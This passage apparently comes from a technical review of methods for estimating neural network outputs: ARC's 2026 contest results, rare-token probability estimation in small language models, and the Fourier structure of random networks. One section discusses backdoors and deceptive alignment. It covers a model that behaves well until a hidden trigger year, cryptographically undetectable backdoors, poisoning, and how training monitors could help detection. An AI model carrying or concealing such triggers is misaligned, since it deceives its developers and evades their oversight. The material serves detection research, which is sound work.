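Heraty's write-up explains why. The 66,048 directions already average every polynomial of degree 5 or less exactly, so subtracting such a polynomial does not change the estimate. The lowest degree that could help is 6, which accounts for only about 14% of the design's expected error. Heraty tried 128 degree-6 functions, which explained 0.24% of the error and took 4% more computation. Another entrant, qi_zhang5, found the same effect with evenly spread Sobol points. A linear control variate improved plain sampling by a factor of 1.42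 but the Sobol estimate by a factor of only 1.04.

The high-degree tail also limits how much such corrections could improve plain sampling. The entrant trim_qewas found that 10% to 16% of the output variance was at Hermite degree 7 or above, so removing every lower term perfectly would reduce the sampling error by a factor of about 6 to 10. With 256 inputs, there are about 4 × 10¹¹ terms up to degree 6, which is more than the number of operations in the budget, so nobody could have computed them one by one.

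Corrections applied inside the network worked better. Team Puffi computed the mean activations at layer 9 analytically and compared them with the averages over the spherical design. The team then used a fitted linear map to predict how the difference would affect the final layer. Subtracting three quarters of the predicted effect lowered the squared error by 17.6% and gave a score of 9.1 × 10⁻⁸.

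This works only as well as the analytic means it relies on. The entrant mliston found that a correction at layer 24 would remove 45% of the error if the means there were essentially exact, and that correcting at a later layer would remove more. But with means from an ordinary analytic estimator, moving the correction to a later layer made the result worse.

### The analytic error floor and the oracle tests

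Entrants who tried both approaches in Phase 1 usually did better with sampling. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* reports scores of 1.77 × 10⁻⁶ with an analytic estimator and 3.07 × 10⁻⁷ with a sampler. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes switching from an analytic estimator to a sampler, which improved the score by a factor of 23.

The analytic estimators had an error floor that more computation did not lower. The entrant amalgonim put the floor for one family of them at 8.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is higher than the error of plain sampling with the full budget. Much of this error builds up through the layers. According to trim_qewas, 95% of the error after a typical layer is carried forward from the previous layer by the weights. Team Puffi's purely analytic entry, which used a compressed fourth cumulant, had 77% lower error than the factorized K = 3 algorithm, but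 its error was still about eight times that of the spherical design on the same networks.

To find out how much such methods could improve, trim_qewas ran *oracle tests*. An oracle test replaces a quantity inside the estimator with its true value, measured beforehand with a huge sample, and shows how much the error falls. A better way of computing that quantity can't reduce the error by more than this, as long as the rest of the estimator stays the same.

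With the true means and covariances at every layer, the score was 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. Adding each neuron's true skewness and kurtosis (its standardized third and fourth cumulants) lowered it to 8.2 × 10⁻⁹. Pepper (2026) ran a similar test in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* while training a neural network to do the propagation. True means and second moments gave a squared error of 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, or a score of 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ if the estimator uses no more than a tenth of the budget. The two tests roughly agree. With perfect covariances, an analytic method would have scored slightly better than the best documented designs. Most of the further gain requires information about how far the activations are from Gaussian.

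trim_qewas drew a stronger conclusion, that no method based on moments could win, because the leading score was 5.4 times better than even the full oracle's. That argument failed when the organizers removed the top two entries, whose accuracy no published technique could explain. The leader after the removal, ednacob, had a score of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, more than twice the full oracle's. The tests still suggest that means and covariances alone would not have been enough to win, since their oracle score is three times ednacob's.

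Replacing a single quantity with its true value can also be misleading. When trim_qewas put the true variances into a tuned estimator and changed nothing else, the estimator's error grew by a factor of 8.5 because its fitted constants had been compensating for the wrong variances.

### Where sampling overtakes analysis

Phase 1 changed the depth but not the width, so it could not show whether depth or width caused the analytic methods' poor results. jamesrahenry compared a basic analytic estimator with plain sampling at five widths and seven depths in a reply to the forum thread *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*. Both methods used the same number of operations, enough for 2n samples at width n. The table gives the analytic estimator's median squared error divided by that of sampling, so a value below 1 means the analytic estimator was more accurate.

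| Layers | Width 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 24 | 2.70 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 2.68 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 0.78 |

Sampling overtakes the analytic estimator between 16 and 24 layers at widths 64 and 128, at about 32 layers at width 256, between 32 and 48 at width 512, and beyond 48 at width 1,024. The Phase 1 shape is almost exactly at the crossover point, with a ratio of 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.38). Estimators with fitted corrections had errors 5 to 10 times lower than this basic one, so sampling overtakes them only at greater depths.

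Most of the pattern follows from the ratio of depth L to width n. If the error scales as (L/n)^K, as Wu and colleagues conjectured, an estimator with K = 2 has a variance-normalized error of order (L/n)². Sampling with 2n inputs has an error of 1/(2n), so the ratio of analytic to sampling error should be proportional to L²/n. Doubling the width should halve this ratio, and doubling the depth should quadruple it.

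Both predictions fit the wider and shallower networks well. With 8 layers, the ratio falls from 0.49 to 0.03 as the width grows sixteenfold. At width 1,024, it rises from 0.03 with 8 layers to 0.12 with 16. The fit is poor for the narrow, deep networks, where the ratio falls between 32 and 48 layers instead of rising.

If the ratio is proportional to L²/n, the crossover depth grows as the square root of the width. A wider network makes the analytic estimate more accurate, but in this comparison it also lets sampling use more inputs, so the value of L/n at which sampling becomes the better method depends on the width.

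The contest's larger budget allows higher orders of cumulant propagation. Sampling with 65,000 inputs has a variance-normalized error of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The conjectured error for K = 3, leaving out unknown constants, is 2 × 10⁻³ at the Phase 1 shape and 4 × 10⁻⁶ at the Phase 2 shape. AIcrowd announced that the organizers had chosen wider, shallower networks for Phase 2 to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The Phase 2 results are therefore good evidence about wide networks, but they don't show that anyone has solved the problem of depth.

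### Third cumulants at width 1,024

ARC's example program for Phase 2, which tracks only means and covariances, scored 3.9 × 10⁻⁷, three times better than plain sampling's 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) reports a score of 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ from a weighted average of covariance propagation and sampling.

Adding third cumulants made a much larger difference. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes an estimator with a squared error of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ that uses a quarter of the budget. Its score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ is about 200 times better than sampling's, and its squared error is about 56 times lower than that of sampling with the whole budget. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote all the code, while 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments.

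The estimator is based on the factorized K = 3 algorithm of Wu and colleagues, which would have cost 3.7 times the budget at this shape. A full table of third cumulants would have about a billion entries, but the next ReLU layer uses only a small part of it. Writing Z_i for the input to neuron i, the ReLU step requires

- the mean of each neuron's input and the covariance of each pair,
- the third cumulant of each neuron with itself, κ(Z_i, Z_i, Z_i), which measures its skewness,
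- the slice κ(Z_i, Z_i, Z_j), in which one neuron appears twice and another once.

The slice has about a million entries. When 504aldo supplied exact values for the skewness and the slice, the estimator reproduced the result of the full calculation. Keeping only the skewness and the slice after each layer made the error about 45 times worse. The next layer's slice also depends on the third cumulants of three different neurons.

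The estimator therefore keeps this information in factored form, as the original algorithm does, with a separate set of matrices for the third cumulants that each ReLU layer creates. By the end, it holds up to 15 sets. Processing them accounts for 95% of the computation, even though 504aldo found a more efficient way to combine them and compressed the older ones.

The table shows how much the final error rises when the estimator leaves something out. The measurements come from several versions of the program, so the factors are approximate.

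| What the estimator leaves out | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|
| The fourth-cumulant correction | 2 |
| The third cumulants created by one earlier layer | 4 |
| The skewness at the final layer | 10 |
| Third cumulants of three different neurons, after each layer | 45 |
| All third cumulants | 185 |

Leaving out the covariances as well would reduce the method to K = 1, whose error shrinks only as 1/n. Correcting individual neurons for skewness and kurtosis, without third cumulants between neurons, gave no improvement over using only means and covariances. The slice also has to be accurate. By 504aldo's estimate, a relative error of 2.2% in the slice raises the final squared error by about 10%.

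The fourth-cumulant correction in the augmented K = 3 algorithm adds very little computation because it approximates most of a matrix of fourth-order information. Carrying the full matrix through the network would have used nearly the whole budget. 504aldo noticed that, off the diagonal, this matrix is close to a multiple of the covariance matrix, with one multiplier per layer. Using this approximation reduced the error from 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, compared with 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ for the full matrix. The diagonal must still be calculated properly, because approximating it in the same way made the error 15 times worse.

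Nobody has explained why the approximation works. Another entrant tested it on a different slice of the fourth cumulant and found it nearly exact in the first layer but almost useless by the fifteenth. 504aldo replied that the estimator uses a different matrix, and corrected the original description, which had mixed up values from before and after the ReLU. On eight networks, the corrected relation explains at least 95% of the variation from the third layer onwards. 504aldo fitted the multipliers to the same eight networks, but they don't need to be precise, since changing all of them by 10% raised the error by at most 2.3%.

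The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to learn general methods from the contest, so its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* state that the organizers are less interested in entries that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code optimized by language models. 504aldo's program has some fitted constants, but most of its accuracy comes from formulas that Wu and colleagues derived.

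Sampling could not usefully correct this estimator either. 504aldo calculated that combining the two would be worthwhile only if control variates reduced the sampling variance by a factor of 33 to 300, and the best one available reduced it by a factor of 1.5. On 10 September the leading entry, by marius_binner, had an error of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ and used 16% of the budget. 504aldo could not work out how it achieved this, but suspected that it carried more fourth-cumulant information in a form that needed much less compute.

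## Rare outputs and hidden triggers

The comparisons so far measure an estimator's error against the variance of a single output. This works poorly for rare outputs, because an estimator that always returns zero already scores well. Error relative to the true probability is a more useful measure, and by it low-degree estimates can be very poor.

### Two thresholds at once

Let X and Y be standard Gaussian variables with correlation 0.5, and suppose a failure occurs only when both exceed 3. Each exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. If X and Y were independent, the probability of failure would be 1.8 × 10⁻⁶.

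To account for the correlation, we expand the function that equals 1 above 3 and 0 below it. For k ≥ 1, its Hermite coefficient is φ(3) · He_{k−1}(3), where φ(3) = 0.00443 is the Gaussian density at 3. The average of He_j(X) · He_k(Y) is zero unless j = k, when it is k! · 0.5ᵏ. The failure probability is therefore

0.00135² + φ(3)² · Σ 0.5ᵏ · He_{k−1}(3)² / k!,

where the sum starts at k = 1. This is the covariance series of Wright and colleagues with a threshold in place of the ReLU. Wu and colleagues trace the version for step functions back to a 1941 paper by Kendall.

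| Highest degree kept | Estimate | Share of the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 × 10⁻⁵ | 2% |
| 1 | 1.16 × 10⁻⁵ | 14% |
| 2 | 3.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 41% |
| 3 | 5.99 × 10⁻⁵ | 73% |
| 4 | 7.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 93% |
| 5 | 8.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 99% |
| All | 8.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |

The degree-1 estimate is about one-seventh of the true value, but its squared error divided by the variance is 6 × 10⁻⁵, about the same as sampling with 17,000 runs. By the same measure, always answering zero is as accurate as sampling with about 12,000 runs.

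The degree-1 estimate is so inaccurate because degree 1 holds only 1.5% of the variance of a threshold at 3, compared with 64% for a threshold at 0. Terms up to degree 5 together hold only 54% of the variance for the threshold at 3, but the series still gets within 1% of the answer by degree 5 because the factor 0.5ᵏ shrinks the higher terms. Weaker correlations shrink these terms further. At a correlation of 1/16, which is typical of two neurons in a random network of width 256, the degree-1 estimate is 12% too low and the degree-2 estimate is less than 2% too low.

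### One pattern out of a million

Now let f equal 1 on a single pattern a of 20 signs and 0 on the other 1,048,575. Then f is the product of the 20 factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2. The expanded product has 2²⁰ terms, each with coefficient ±2⁻²⁰. Of these, 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351 have degree 3 or below, so they hold about 0.13% of the squared weight.

The constant term is still exactly right on uniform inputs, but the degree-3 polynomial can greatly underestimate how often the function fires when the input distribution changes. Suppose that each sign now matches the trigger with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. The function then fires with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, while the polynomial predicts 0.07%. Uniform testing would find this failure only about once in a million inputs.

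Every rare event on fair signs has this problem to some extent. By the *level-k inequality*, proved in O'Donnell's textbook, an event of probability p has total squared weight at most p² · ((2e/k) · ln(1/p))ᵏ at degrees up to k, if k is at most 2 ln(1/p). Its total squared weight over all degrees is p, so any event with probability one in a billion has at most about 0.005% of its weight at degree 3 or below.

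High degree doesn't always make an event hard to analyze. Anyone who knows that f is a product of 20 separate checks can multiply their probabilities to get the right answer for both input distributions. An estimator needs either such structure or some way to reach the rare inputs.

### Rare tokens in small language models

Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on transformers, the type of network used in modern language models. Their three models had 1, 2 and 4 layers, a width of 512 units and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens (words or pieces of words). Given an input, a model computes a score called a *logit* for every token and outputs the token with the highest score. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a particular token.

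The researchers used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python code, Spanish words and shouted text in capital letters. Apart from a few fixed tokens, they drew the token at each position independently. To estimate the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, and picked 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The estimators could make only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, so plain sampling would usually miss a given target. The reference values are rough at the low end, since an event with probability 10⁻⁹ turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

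*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the target more likely, then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution, each hit on it counts as only 1/1,000. The correction keeps the estimate unbiased, but a badly chosen distribution can miss most of the inputs that matter. Wu and Hilton tried two ways of choosing it:

- *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS) uses gradients to measure how much each token at each position raises the target's logit on average, and makes the helpful tokens more likely. The positions stay independent.
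- *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and spending longer on inputs where the target's logit is high. It can therefore favor combinations of tokens. The researchers adapted its steps from a method for finding jailbreaks.

ITGIS in effect uses a degree-1 approximation of the logit, but only to choose which inputs to sample. A poor approximation makes the estimate noisier or causes it to miss the event, whereas using the approximation itself as the answer would carry its error into the result.

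*Activation extrapolation* instead fits a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and estimates the probability from its tail. The simplest version, *Gaussian Logit Difference*, treats the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit as Gaussian. *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) splits each final activation vector into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder uncorrelated with it, then pairs every first part with every remainder, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and sorting lets QLD count the successes without checking each pair. If the target needs an unusual value of both parts, each with probability 10⁻⁴, the sample contains about 6 or 7 of each, so QLD gets about 43 successful pairs, compared with an expected 0.0007 successes from plain sampling.

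Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of the two. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, and QLD beat the Gaussian method, which was barely better than always giving the best constant estimate. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are further from linear and respond more to interactions between tokens. The results also varied a lot between input distributions. ITGIS did much better on Spanish words, while MHIS did better on hexadecimal strings.

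Wu and Hilton still want methods that don't depend on finding failures. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, so importance sampling would estimate that hash's probability as zero, but treating the hash as random gives a sensible estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to finding failures and training on them, which engineers already do and call *adversarial training*. Training could lower an extrapolated estimate without any examples of the failure.

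The experiments differ greatly from the failures that worry safety researchers. Real inputs don't consist of independent tokens, and a filter could block a single dangerous token. Wu and Hilton point out that a harmful outcome more often involves a long chain of generated text or actions.

### Later work on language models

Parulekar and Liu reran the benchmark in 2026 and found that the ranking of methods depends on the error measure. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often found no triggering input and returned exactly zero, which has an infinite Itakura–Saito loss. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by fitting a correction to each method's estimates, but the fit used the true probabilities, which are unavailable in practice. QLD never returned zero, but it tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. Its two parts are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent.

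Parulekar and Liu's own method starts with a population of activation vectors drawn from a fitted heavy-tailed distribution. Each round, it discards the vectors furthest from producing the target token, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random while keeping them past the cutoff. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If half are kept each time, thirty rounds are enough to reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. This method scored better than QLD at all three model sizes when the score treated over- and underestimates alike. QLD scored better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because its estimates were biased upward. The new method's errors varied more from token to token, and some of its estimates were far too low because the fitted distribution had the wrong tail.

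Other researchers have studied whole responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to harmful answers. It alters a model's activations to make such answers more likely, draws 1,000 responses per query from the altered model, and reweights them. The advantage over plain sampling was larger for rarer behavior. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and periodically shifts the sampling budget towards partly written responses that seem likely to end in the failure, based on the model's internal activations.

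Choosing a good signal can be as hard as the original problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which targets models that act as agents, notes that an event of probability μ appears about once in 1/μ ordinary runs, leaving very little data for learning a score. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely the model is to misbehave on each query in a test set, then extrapolates from the worst queries to the much larger number a deployed model will receive. This assumes that future queries will resemble the tested ones.

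All of these methods get their information from running the model. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) said that methods based on finding failures performed best on language models, and that ARC had gone back to simpler networks to develop alternatives.

### Tails of random networks

In the random-network paper that followed, Wu and colleagues tested rare outputs on networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. They replaced the last ReLU with a function that equals 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They estimated this probability for 205 sets of random weights, using the factorized K = 3 version of cumulant propagation, which carries approximate cumulants through the layers.

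Cumulant propagation used about as much computation as sampling 5,695 inputs. Estimating a probability from that many samples is less accurate than answering zero once the probability falls below 1/5,695, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At probabilities 100 times lower, around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, cumulant propagation still had a relative error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computation would have a relative error of about 1,000% there, and would need about 6.3 million inputs, about 1,100 times as many, to reach 30%.

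Cumulant propagation outperformed every alternative until the probability fell to roughly 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695. At lower probabilities, no method was much better than predicting zero.

The alternatives help explain the result. One estimated the mean and variance of the threshold's input from samples and assumed a Gaussian shape. Another also estimated the third cumulant from samples. Adding the third cumulant improved the estimates, and computing it from the weights instead of from samples improved them further.

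Small departures from a Gaussian matter far more in the tail. For an input with mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant of 0.1, the first Hermite correction changes the probability of exceeding 0 by about 1%, but raises the probability of exceeding 3 by 44%. At a threshold of 5, the correction is twice as large as the Gaussian probability itself, so there is little reason to trust a series that stops at this term. The hardest cases in the experiment lie in this range, since a Gaussian variable has a 2 × 10⁻⁸ probability of exceeding its mean by more than about 5.5 standard deviations.

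Random weights contain no deliberate structure, though, and the most worrying rare failures might depend on exactly that.

### Triggers that someone has hidden

A rare output of a random network comes from many ordinary contributions that happen to reinforce each other. A hidden trigger, or *backdoor*, is a specific condition that switches a model to different behavior. If a network's outputs lie between 0 and 1, adding a trigger that fires on one pattern of 20 signs changes each Fourier coefficient by at most 2⁻²⁰. For a 200-sign pattern, the limit is 2⁻²⁰⁰. A method that estimates a modest number of coefficients with ordinary accuracy therefore can't detect the change.

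A trigger can also arise without an attacker. Hilton describes a model that internally checks whether the year is 2032 and behaves well until then. This is an example of *deceptive alignment*, in which a model acts as its developers want only while it might be under test. Testers could write fake news articles from 2032, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies. Hilton proposes randomizing the details testers can't predict, such as the president's name, so that at least some of the articles would be convincing. An estimator would then analyze the model's internals. If it found three neurons that each detect one detail, and found that the model behaves badly when all three fire, it could estimate the probability of the bad behavior without an input that activates all three.

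This depends on being able to recognize the checks. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant behavior that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with the full weights and training data. We therefore can't expect an estimator that is given only the finished network to get every such case right.

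ARC's reply is to give the estimator information from training as well as the finished network. The step that puts a trigger into the weights may reveal information that is very hard to recover afterwards. In Winer's plan, the program that tracks training would give the estimator this information as advice. For the 20-sign trigger, the advice could simply be the pattern, which someone with only the finished function might have to try a million inputs to find.

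Watching the weight updates may not be enough. In one construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the malicious trainer runs the normal algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers, which still look random to someone who inspects them. A monitor would have to see how the trainer chose these numbers, or the customer would have to supply them. Wu and colleagues allow for this by asking for access to the selection process when an adversary chose the weights.

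The estimator may also have to use advice it can't verify. ARC imagines a training process that tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. A monitor that saw the search could report the high average, but might have no short proof that the estimator could check. ARC accepts this because the monitor is part of the training setup and the accuracy guarantee covers both together. Making the advice checkable would multiply the estimator's permitted running time by the number of parameters, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

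The prospects for detection are better when the trigger enters only through labels in the training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) observes that a training procedure that installs a trigger this way learns to recognize it from examples, so a trigger that is too hard to learn can't be installed by this method. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can rerun the procedure to get a working detector.

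Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together. When recovering the secret meant solving a problem cryptographers believe is hard, both stayed at chance. The result doesn't cover triggers written directly into the weights or planted through the random numbers used in training. It also assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, which a defender wouldn't have for a failure that has never occurred.

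## Which functions networks compute on binary inputs

A trigger that fires on a single pattern of 20 signs has almost all its Fourier weight at high degree, but a network computes such a trigger only if an attacker builds it in or the network learns it in training. An ordinary network's high-degree weight depends on its activation function, its depth and what it learned. For a network with random parameters, we can calculate the expected Fourier weight at every degree.

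### One random layer

Take a network with one hidden layer, no biases and independent Gaussian weights with mean zero. Give it two strings x and y of n signs, and let ρ be their correlation, (x₁y₁ + … + xₙyₙ)/n. Strings that differ in a quarter of their positions have ρ = 0.5. The average of f(x)f(y) over the random weights depends only on ρ. Dividing it by the average of f(x)² gives the correlation between the two outputs, C(ρ). Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, expand the activation function g in Hermite polynomials to get

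C(ρ) = p₀ + p₁ρ + p₂ρ² + …, where p_k = h_k² / (k! · E[g(z)²]).

Here z is a standard Gaussian and h_k is the degree-k coefficient from the covariance series of Wright and colleagues. The p_k are nonnegative and sum to 1.

When n is large, p_k is also the expected share of the network's Fourier weight at degree k. Multiplying out ρᵏ gives terms that are each a product of k factors of the form xᵢyᵢ. Nearly all of these terms use k different positions, so they equal x_S · y_S for some set S of size k. Averaging the product of the network's Fourier expansions at x and y over its parameters gives the same kind of sum, with the expected value of c(S)² multiplying x_S · y_S. Matching the coefficients in the two sums gives the expected share at each degree. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, prove a more general version and show that Gaussian inputs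 give nearly the same result in high dimensions.

For a ReLU, E[g(z)²] is 1/2, and the shares are

| Degree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact share | 1/π | 1/2 | 1/(2π) | 0 | 1/(24π) | |
| Percentage | 32% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

The degree-0 share is the square of the expected output, as a fraction of the average squared output. This calculation is an annealed average, so it gives the typical size of a network's expected output but not its sign, which depends on the particular weights.

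### What depth does

In a wide network, the correlation that leaves one layer is the correlation that enters the next. Two hidden layers therefore give C(C(ρ)), and expanding this as a power series gives the new weights. For a ReLU,

C(ρ) = (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)) / π.

Applying this function repeatedly gives the following shares for very wide ReLU networks without biases.

| Hidden layers | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 and above | Part of the variance above degree 1 |
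|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 50% | 18% | 27% |
| 2 | 49% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | 68% | 14% | 18% | 56% |
| 8 | 83% | 5% | 12% | 70% |

As ReLU networks get deeper, they become closer to constant functions, and their remaining variance moves to higher degrees. The average degree, weighted by each degree's share, is the slope of C at ρ = 1. That slope is 1 for a ReLU, and by the chain rule it stays 1 at any depth. With eight layers, only 17% of the weight is nonconstant, so the average degree of that part is 1/0.17, or about 6. In the 2026 contest, one entrant found 10% to 16% of the variance of 32-layer networks at degree 7 or above. With one hidden layer, that share is below 1%.

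The drift toward constants also makes sampling more accurate relative to the mean. With one hidden layer, the output's standard deviation is about 1.5 times the typical size of its mean. With 32 layers, it is about a sixth of the mean if the network is very wide. Sampling error is proportional to the standard deviation, so an analytic estimate whose error stays a fixed percentage of the mean becomes less accurate relative to sampling as layers are added.

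Dunbar and Aaronson proved that, as depth grows, a network's outputs on different inputs become nearly independent exactly when its activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over standard Gaussian inputs. Tanh meets this condition, while ReLU and GELU do not. ReLU meets it if we subtract its mean, 1/√(2π).

The proof uses the shape of C, which is convex between 0 and 1 and passes through (1, 1) because its coefficients are nonnegative and add up to 1. If the activation averages zero, C(0) is 0 and the curve lies below the diagonal. Every layer then reduces a positive correlation, which falls exponentially with depth. If the average is not zero, C(0) is positive, which keeps the correlation from falling to zero. For a plain ReLU, the curve lies above the diagonal up to 1, so the outputs on any two inputs become more alike with each layer.

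For the shifted ReLU, the degree-1 share is 73% with one hidden layer and 0.73⁸, or about 8%, with eight. The slope at ρ = 1 is 1.47, so the average degree grows to about 21 after eight layers. The expected output of such a network over fair signs is close to zero and easy to guess, but its low-degree terms are little help in estimating its average over a narrower set of inputs.

The theorem assumes that the weight variance keeps the size of the activations constant from layer to layer. It also omits corrections of order 1/width. Making these corrections as small as the remaining correlations usually requires a width that grows exponentially with depth. Dunbar and Aaronson wanted networks that behave like random functions to test an ARC conjecture that extremely unlikely properties of random circuits always have short explanations.

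In 2019, Yang and Salman drew 10,000 random networks with seven ±1 inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons each, and kept only the sign of each output. With ReLU, a single function came up more than 10% of the time. They calculated that over 80% of the weight is at degree 0, compared with 49% in the table. The difference is mainly because their networks had random biases. With erf, an S-shaped function similar to tanh, no function came up twice when the weights were large enough.

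Calculations for a 32-layer erf network give all 64 odd-degree coefficients the same expected square. More than half of the weight is therefore at degree 3, which has 35 of the 64 coefficients. In any fully connected network of this kind, the expected square of a single coefficient never increases from one odd degree to the next, or from one even degree to the next. But the number of coefficients at each degree can grow faster than their expected squares shrink, so the total weight need not be concentrated at low degrees.

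Networks of spiking neurons, which accumulate input over time and fire when the total crosses a threshold, can also compute mostly low-degree functions. *Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (Araya, Datres and Kutyniok, 2025) proves that wide random networks of these neurons have most of their Fourier weight at low degree on average. In the paper's experiments, training tended to make the networks even less sensitive to noise.

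### Why training finds low-degree terms first

Suppose we train a one-hidden-layer ReLU network to output the product of k signs, x_S, and its outputs start near zero. Consider a neuron with input weights w and output weight a, and let h(x) be 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the average squared error with respect to wᵢ is −2a times

E[x_S · xᵢ · h(x)].

This is a Fourier coefficient of the halfspace h. If i is in S, the two copies of xᵢ cancel and leave the coefficient on the other k − 1 signs. The squared coefficients at degree k − 1 sum to at most 1, and there are roughly n^(k−1) of them, so a typical one is of order n^(−(k−1)/2). With n = 100, the gradient toward a single input is of order 1, while the gradient toward a product of four inputs is of order 1/1,000. Distinguishing the smaller gradient from sampling noise takes about a million examples.

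A high-degree term is much easier to learn when the target also contains lower-degree terms that lead up to it. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare the product x₁x₂x₃x₄ with the *staircase*

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄.

The staircase and the single product both have degree 4. In the staircase, the network can learn x₁ immediately. Its neurons then depend strongly on x₁, so h has a large coefficient on x₁. As a result, the term x₁x₂ produces a large gradient toward x₂. The same happens with x₃ and then x₄. Stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at each step learns the staircase in a number of steps proportional to n. For the single product, Abbe and colleagues expect about n³ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

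The *leap* of a function measures this difference. For each ordering of the function's nonzero terms, consider the largest number of new inputs that any one term introduces. The leap is the smallest such number over all orderings. The staircase has leap 1, and the single product x₁x₂x₃x₄ has leap 4. Adding x₁x₂ to the product reduces the leap to 2, because the product then introduces only x₃ and x₄. For Gaussian inputs the leap also counts powers, so He₃(z₁) has leap 3. Its *information exponent*, the lowest positive degree in its Hermite expansion, is also 3.

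An earlier paper, *The merged-staircase property* (2022), showed that leap 1 is necessary and nearly sufficient for two-layer networks to learn a function of a few inputs in a number of steps proportional to n. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a function with leap ℓ takes about n^(ℓ−1) steps, or n steps if ℓ is 1. The conjecture covers only functions that depend on a fixed number of inputs, and it excludes a negligible set of coefficients. The group proved a version of it for two-layer networks trained with a modified procedure on certain functions of Gaussian inputs.

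In one of their experiments, a network of 300 neurons with 100 sign inputs learned

x₁ + x₁x₂⋯x₅ + x₁x₂⋯x₉ + x₁x₂⋯x₁₄.

The error stayed level for long periods and dropped each time the network learned a new term. The four terms have equal coefficients, so a quarter of the target's variance is at degree 14, and a truncation at degree 9 would leave it out. Training that favors low-degree terms can still produce a network with a lot of high-degree weight if the target has lower-degree terms that lead up to the high-degree ones.

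The preference for low degree also affects what a network outputs on inputs that the training data never covered. If x₃ is always +1 during training, the functions x₁ and x₁x₃ fit the data equally well, and a network biased toward low degree will learn x₁. If the inputs are later independent signs with mean 0.5, x₁ averages 0.5 while x₁x₃ averages 0.25. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that what counts as low degree depends on the architecture. In a simplified attention model, changing how the network represents positions changes the set of basic functions in which it prefers low degree, so the degree in the original inputs is not enough to predict which function the network will learn.

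### Sparse and dense parities

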